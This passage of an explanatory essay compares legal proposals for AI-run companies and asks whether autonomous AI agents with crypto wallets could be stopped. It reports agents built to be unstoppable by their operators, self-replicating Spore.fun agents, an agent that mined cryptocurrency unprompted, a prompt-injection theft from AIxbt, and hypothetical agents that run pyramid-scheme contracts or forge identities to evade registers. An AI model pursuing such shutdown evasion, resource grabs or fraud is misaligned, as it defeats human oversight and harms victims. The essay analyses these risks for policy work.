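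Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that courts do not normally set aside a statute's text because the result is unfamiliar or alarming. The 2014 essay had compared an autonomous business to a nonprofit that needs little oversight. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a nonprofit has no owners but does have directors, and a court can give them orders or replace them. No court appears to have ruled on a zero-member LLC run by software, so the dispute is still about how judges would rule.

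Bayern's other reply avoids the gap by keeping the founder as the LLC's single member. The founder signs an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the software and gives the member no right to interfere. The LLC then has a member, as every statute requires, but the software still makes the decisions. The founder could also give up the power to rewrite the agreement at will, because the uniform act allows an agreement to make amendments depend on an outsider's approval or some other condition.

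This version is much harder to attack, since people routinely sign contracts that limit their own control of companies. It is also less striking than the original idea, because a known person remains attached to the company and a court that wanted to stop the software would know whom to summon.

Even a successful zero-member LLC would not necessarily free its creator from liability. Bayern pointed out that an LLC protects its members from the company's debts but not from claims over their own wrongdoing, so a designer who carelessly released a dangerous system could still owe damages. A selfish developer would therefore have little reason to form one. Bayern suggested that future statutes might make the company alone responsible for harm done by software, to encourage developers to use a proper legal form.

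### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware has since drafted something close to that. Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, proposes an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager, meaning software that makes decisions and acts on them without routine human supervision. The company, not the agent, would be able to sue and be sued.

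An AIC would have exactly one member, either a human being or a Delaware business entity. In practice the member would be an entity, because the test program in which all AICs must operate does not accept individuals as applicants. If the company loses its member, it dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot change this. That closes the gap Bayern found in the uniform act. An AIC also cannot be the member of another AIC, so two of them could not own each other.

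The draft is less strict about a member who is bound by contract. Normally the member can dissolve the company at any time, but this is not among the listed rules that the operating agreement cannot change, so a member could apparently sign that power away. The test program partly makes up for this by requiring applicants to swear that they are technically able to terminate their agent, and by letting a state official order a company dissolved if, for example, it acts outside its approved purpose.

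The liability rules follow Bayern's suggestion if the company was "adequately capitalized" when the harm occurred. In that case, a victim cannot hold the member liable merely because the company was the member's instrument. To be adequately capitalized, the company must, among other things, have assets that exceed its liabilities plus a minimum that Delaware's Secretary of State sets. The member loses the protection from liability if it used the company for fraud or willful lawbreaking, or let the company do business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. Because intent is hard to prove in software, the draft presumes that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable results of its actions.

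The condition may undo the protection because it requires the member to keep adding money so that the company stays adequately capitalized. Creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose an AIC with $1 million in assets becomes liable for $20 million in damage. Read literally, the condition requires the member to make up the difference. But another clause provides that the member does not owe the company's debts "by way of contribution" merely for being a member. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses to determine how far the member's liability is limited.

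A committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would choose the participants. Each test could last up to 24 months and could not involve banking. Companies would have to tell customers that the test is temporary and that the state does not endorse it.

Delaware's Secretary of State and the founder of Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership behind the plan, made the case for it in July. They argued in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) that autonomous commerce is already possible and will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, unless the United States offers an accountable way to conduct it. This is a good argument for giving honest businesses a legal form. It is weaker as a response to the anonymous systems they worry about, because people who want to avoid courts are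 unlikely to apply for a program that requires capital, activity logs and a way to shut the agent down.

Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that the proposal was still a draft and had not been introduced in the General Assembly. She also pointed out that the public would have no right to see many of the records that companies submit to the state. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each house to pass because it imposes a tax and fees.

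### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

Argentina's proposal is further along and sounds more radical. Existing Argentine law makes no provision for a company without persons, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill for a new company law that became known for allowing "non-human corporations". Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that the bill would make human shareholders optional.

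The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is more conventional than that. It defines a company as one or more persons who commit contributions to a business. An "automated company" is a company of any ordinary type that does its normal work through algorithms or AI agents, without employees, so it would still have owners. The only alternative to human shareholders is for another company to hold the shares, which company law already allows. The automated company pays out of its own assets for any damage its systems cause.

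The draft also creates a special type of company for DAOs. One or more people must represent it, and their names go in the public register. It needs a promoter, who signs the founding document and sets the company up. Stanciuc notes that the promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. But that liability ends once the company is properly registered, so it would not cover harm the software does years later. The representatives are liable for deliberate harm, abuse of their powers, and breaches of the law or their instructions. If the software injures someone and no human has done anything wrong, the victim can probably collect only from the company.

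Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the plan before the Senate in June. He saw no reason to think that such companies would be less safe, according to Ybarra's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). By August the government had made a concession. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person, and El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concluded that a company with no human involvement was now ruled out. That may be too strong, because the same article says the responsible party could be a human or a legal person, and a legal person can be another company. The nearest human might then be a manager of that second company, unless it is automated too.

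The bill was still before Congress in late September. Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) warned that it would make Argentina a laboratory of artificial impunity. The article describes the bill as granting legal personhood to AI, but under the draft the company is the legal person, as in Delaware. The lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, has a separate bill on automated companies and DAOs, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, whose title mentions human responsibility.

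## How far the precedent carries to AI agents

A vending machine is automated because it releases a drink when someone pays and makes no choices. The DAO was automated in the same sense. Its code counted votes and sent ether, and it would pay one holder thirty times just as it would pay once. An AI agent is autonomous because it chooses its own steps toward a goal. An agent told to increase its savings might trade, launch a product or hire someone, and its operator may not know in advance which. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) quotes a similar contrast from a talk by Tomasz Stanczak, founder of the Ethereum software company Nethermind. He said that smart contracts are strict and almost never make mistakes, while agents built on language models hallucinate and make surprising decisions.

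Whether anyone can switch a system off is separate from how rigid its rules are. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, call a system "sovereign" if no single party can end it. A program that follows rigid rules can be very hard to stop, while an agent that acts independently may run on a cloud provider that could shut it down in a moment. The DAO was rigid and hard to stop. Most AI agents differ on both counts, so its history bears most directly on a rarer kind of agent, one that makes its own choices and runs where no single party can stop it.

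### Agents with wallets and operators

Banks require customers to identify themselves, but anyone can create a cryptocurrency account without registering. Software that holds the account's private key can then pay a bill without anyone's approval. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two fields combine, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) see the lack of registration as one of the attractions of cryptocurrency for AI agents, though they want better evidence that it works better than ordinary payment systems.

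An AI agent with its own crypto wallet still depends on whoever runs it. Hu and colleagues describe a typical agent as running on a central server and calling a commercial AI model at every step. The agent's owner pays for those calls and can end them at any time, and the company that provides the model can ban the account. In either case, the money stays in the wallet but the agent can no longer spend it. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" as a danger of merging AI agents with both cryptocurrency and decentralization, but a wallet provides only the cryptocurrency.

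Much of the work on agent payments assumes that a human or an institution remains in charge. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that the economic value will come from letting people safely delegate more kinds of actions, rather than from making agents as autonomous as possible.

Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026 as an experiment, shows how much people can already delegate to an AI agent. Quinn reports that the agent, Luna, decides what to stock and what to charge, hires the employees and writes monthly updates for the shop's blog. Luna makes far more decisions than The DAO's code did. But an AI agent has no legal standing to sign a lease or employ anyone, so there must be a person or company behind the shop, who can presumably switch Luna off.

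### Agents that nobody can switch off alone

Some developers try to remove the operator's ability to shut an agent down. They let the agent rent computing from many independent machine owners, pay them in cryptocurrency, and keep its private key inside sealed hardware that the owners cannot inspect. This self-hosted agent resembles the self-copying cloud service that Buterin imagined in 2014.

| | Who decides | Who holds the assets | Who can stop it | Who can be sued |
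|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bitcoin** | Fixed rules, which developers and miners can change together | Each user | Nobody without a majority of the network | Individuals, for what they did themselves |
| **The DAO** | Token holders, from proposals the curators let through | A smart contract | Ethereum's users, by a hard fork | Probably the token holders who ran it, and Slock.it |
| **Andon Market** | An AI agent | Presumably the business behind the shop | Presumably the same business | Presumably the same business |
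| **Self-hosted AI agent** | An AI agent | The agent's own wallet | No single party, if the design works | Whoever launched it, if anyone can find them |

Hu and Rong give a reason for each supplier that such an agent relies on to disclaim responsibility. Cable companies carry traffic without reading it. The machine's owner cannot see what the sealed hardware is doing, and the manufacturer designed the hardware so that it could not get in remotely itself. These are good reasons not to blame a supplier for failing to notice a harmful agent. They are less convincing once someone has told the supplier about the agent, because a machine's owner can unplug it without knowing what is inside. The difficulty is finding all the machines and getting their owners to act before the agent moves elsewhere.

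There is little evidence so far on whether real agents are this hard to stop. Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying such agents and analyzed ten recorded talks, most of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit. The interviewees did not agree on what a decentralized agent is. One had built an agent whose developer could not log in to its email or Twitter account. Another pointed out that the AI models themselves are not on a blockchain and that the agents mostly act on centralized platforms. A third said most agents would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or their access to outside services.

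Many of the interviewees distrust people, which is why they liked these agents. If the agent holds the private key, its human creators cannot sell off its coins and disappear. But one developer felt legally responsible for an agent's coin, despite not having launched it, because the developer's team controlled whether the agent kept running. The researchers found their subjects by emailing known developers and asking for referrals, so the sample leans toward people who believe in the technology. Their admissions about its weaknesses are therefore more persuasive than their hopes for it.

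The most detailed case is Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024. Each of its agents issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on social media, and used the proceeds to rent computing power. An agent whose token reached a market value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent whose token failed to reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) collected 17,214 posts by the original agent over four months, traced the money on the blockchain, and interviewed two of the developers.

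The agents reproduced, with two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Traders and bots known as snipers had been watching the public wallets that funded new launches, and bought up the offspring's tokens as soon as they appeared. The agents' software then went through two rounds of defensive changes, the first a hasty patch, which suggests that people were still repairing a system they were only supposed to watch.

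The accounts of Spore.fun also conflict on whether anyone could stop an agent. Hu and Rong (2026) write that even the original developers could not terminate one after launch. But a developer told Hu and colleagues that the team had added a kill switch, which stops an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. Both accounts can be true if the switch works only automatically, so that nobody can use it on an agent that is making money. Even so, the developers chose the shutdown conditions when they wrote the software and could have chosen stricter ones.

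Another weakness of sealed hardware, according to Allen and colleagues, is that someone who runs the machine can interrupt an agent and restart it from an earlier saved state, which erases everything it has remembered since. Developers can guard against this by having several machines check each other, but this is hard to do well.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that pay for and extend their own operation a near-term possibility. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a commentary on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, also expects such agents sooner or later. The agents in that incident went rogue, but they did not copy themselves or look for other computers to run on, which one would expect of agents trying to survive a shutdown. The Spore.fun agents failed, but those results are from early 2025 and are weak evidence about what more capable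 models could do.

### The accountability argument

A self-hosted agent does not need a company, but it could gain a legal identity by controlling one. The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies and other legal entities controlled by software would be dangerous. LoPucki thought they would do best in crime and other antisocial business, because having no human in charge is the greatest advantage there.

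In December 2026, Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, made a similar case about what they call machine corporations. Markovic (2026) summarizes it in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. The combined argument has four premises, and the replies address different ones.

**Software can control a company.** LoPucki extended Bayern's reasoning about memberless LLCs to most kinds of legal entity in most countries. Even if courts reject memberless entities, a member can sign away control by contract, so this premise is fairly secure. At least four US states have laws against AI personhood, but these don't affect the premise because, as Hoel and Aguirre point out, a machine corporation is an ordinary company with software in charge.

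**No person in the company can be punished.** The worst that can happen to a machine corporation is a fine or dissolution. Suppose that breaking a rule would earn a company $10 million and carries a one-in-five chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $6 million, so a company run only to maximize profit would break the rule. Human managers can do the same calculation, but they must also weigh the risk of prison. A company that keeps its accounts nearly empty risks even less, because a fine cannot take more than the company has.

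Bayern replied to LoPucki that companies run by people already behave this way. His argument is strong where prosecutors rarely charge executives, because the threat of prosecution then adds little deterrence. It is weaker for outright fraud, for which people do go to prison. Human employees can also refuse an order or report it to the police, and an AI-run company might have no human employees who know enough to do so.

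The premise also concerns only people inside the company, while California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI. According to Markovic, such a defendant cannot escape a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about wrong advice from an airline's chatbot. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the decision as a refusal to separate an AI system from the company using it. These rules work well if a court can reach a developer or user. If the only user is the AI-run company, it cannot use this defense under AB 316, but there is still nobody to imprison.

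The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein draw almost the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of punishing AI. Their article *AI Rights for Human Safety* considers human-level AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. If such a system has no rights, people can switch it off or take what it has whenever they like, so it has little reason not to attack them. Knowing this, people have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Rights to own property, make contracts and sue would let the two sides trade repeatedly, so each would lose future gains by attacking.

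This is a serious reply, because an AI that owns property has something a court can take. But it assumes that the AI values what it can earn by trading more than what it could gain by force or fraud, and that a court can find its property. An agent with many copies and hidden wallets would have less to fear from a judgment against one copy. Salib and Goldstein's case for economic rights is therefore compatible with much of what LoPucki's critics of secrecy would want, such as a register of which assets belong to which AI.

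**It can copy itself and move assets faster than regulators act.** Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of machine corporations registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator acts against one, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can reach to sister companies, and sets up new companies to hold them. People already use shell companies this way, so Bayern's reply applies too. Software would mainly make it cheaper and faster. Copying a program is also easier than copying a business, as Spore.fun's short-lived offspring show.

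*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run companies already have an off-switch, because states create companies and can dissolve them. But dissolving a company does not delete the software that runs it. An agent that can still pay for computing could carry on without a company or take control of another one. Delaware's draft bill handles this better because it requires applicants to be able to terminate the agent itself.

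**Jurisdictions compete for registrations to some extent.** Brakel (2026) notes in *Should AIs be people too?* that President Milei presented Argentina's plan in the *Financial Times*, whose readers include many of the world's investors. LoPucki thought companies could move so easily between legal systems that no single government could enforce a ban on software control. So far the competition has not removed owners, since both the Delaware and Argentine drafts keep them.

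Governments can also regulate companies that operate in their territory, even if those companies are registered elsewhere. Hoel and Aguirre would require at least one known person to control each such company in practice and to answer for its conduct. They also want a national register that links AI agents to the people supervising them. They would forbid agents to reason in ways humans cannot follow, since prosecutors might otherwise be unable to establish a company's intent. They acknowledge that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human.

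In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) explore that weakness. They invent a rule that every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and an heir, then look for ways around it. In their last scenario, an agent buys identity documents, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and becomes its own heir. Though fictional, the scenario is a reasonable warning that a register of responsible humans can't be more reliable than its identity checks.

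### Smart contracts that outlast the agent

Banks are well placed to enforce such rules because they can identify customers and freeze accounts, but cryptocurrency removes much of that control. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) gives the example of an operator who tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit. The agent writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Even if the operator then switches the agent off, the contract keeps taking victims' money because it is a separate program on the blockchain.

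The DAO's contract also ran without its creators, but people had published and promoted it and could explain what they meant it to do. An agent could create many contracts under pseudonyms, and investigators might not be able to tell whether a human or an AI was responsible. A smart contract can also guarantee payment for a completed task, so an agent could hire accomplices who have no reason to trust it. Marino and Juels recommend building kill switches into contracts that agents deploy and testing models for blockchain skills before release.

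The incidents they report are much less serious. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 to an attacker who had slipped it a command. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had begun to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. In the first two cases, the agents' own side lost money through transfers that a bank might have been able to reverse. Only the Alibaba case involves an agent acquiring resources on its own initiative, and its developers caught it.

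Some control remains where cryptocurrency meets the rest of the economy. Exchanges can check their customers' identities, and issuers of stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar) can often freeze the tokens. Marino and Juels think an agent could learn to avoid both controls, for example by using lax exchanges or services that hide where money came from.

### Could the 2016 rescue happen again?

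Nobody has yet tried to recover money from a self-hosted AI agent by rewriting a blockchain, so any assessment of the precedent has to be inferred from The DAO's rescue in 2016, and this one is the author's own. That rescue needed a public ledger, a built-in delay, one identifiable pool of money and a community willing to act.

An AI agent would probably still keep its money on a public blockchain, where anyone who worked out which accounts belonged to it could follow its payments, as the snipers did with Spore.fun. In 2016 people could also read the DAO's code and see what the attacker would have to do next, but they would not be able to read the plans of an agent running inside sealed hardware.

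An AI agent's payments would almost certainly lack the delay that The DAO's code imposed. In 2016 that waiting period gave Ethereum's users time to abandon one plan and agree on another, but an ordinary cryptocurrency payment is final within minutes. Developers could build a waiting period into an agent's wallet, but someone who wanted an unstoppable agent would leave it out.

The 2016 hard fork worked because The DAO's ether was in a known set of contracts. An AI agent's money might also be in one place, but only if the agent had no reason to hide it. Spore.fun's original agent, for example, had a wallet that anyone could look up. An agent that expected people to try to take its money could spread it over many accounts and several blockchains, and each blockchain would need its own hard fork.

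A community willing to fork the network would be the hardest thing to find. Many of the people deciding on the 2016 fork had their own money at stake, and the fork still split the network. The victims of an AI agent's fraud would usually own a tiny part of the currency, so other users would have little reason to risk another split for them unless the agent was dangerous enough to threaten everyone.

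Even a successful fork would take only the agent's money. Without it, the agent could no longer pay for computing and would stop running. But Hu and Fangting point out that anyone could revive such an agent years later by sending it funds. To shut it down permanently, people would also have to find and delete every copy.

The friendly hackers' part of the rescue might be easier to repeat. They emptied The DAO through the same flaw the attacker used, and present-day agents also have flaws. In an experiment called Freysa, people could win a pool of prize money only by persuading the AI agent guarding it to pay. Rescuers might similarly persuade a rogue agent to hand over its funds. But thieves could do so first, as they did with AIxbt, and a more capable agent would be harder to fool.

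If an AI agent held stablecoins, the issuer could freeze them within hours, without a fork or a vote. That would make the agent easier to stop than The DAO was.
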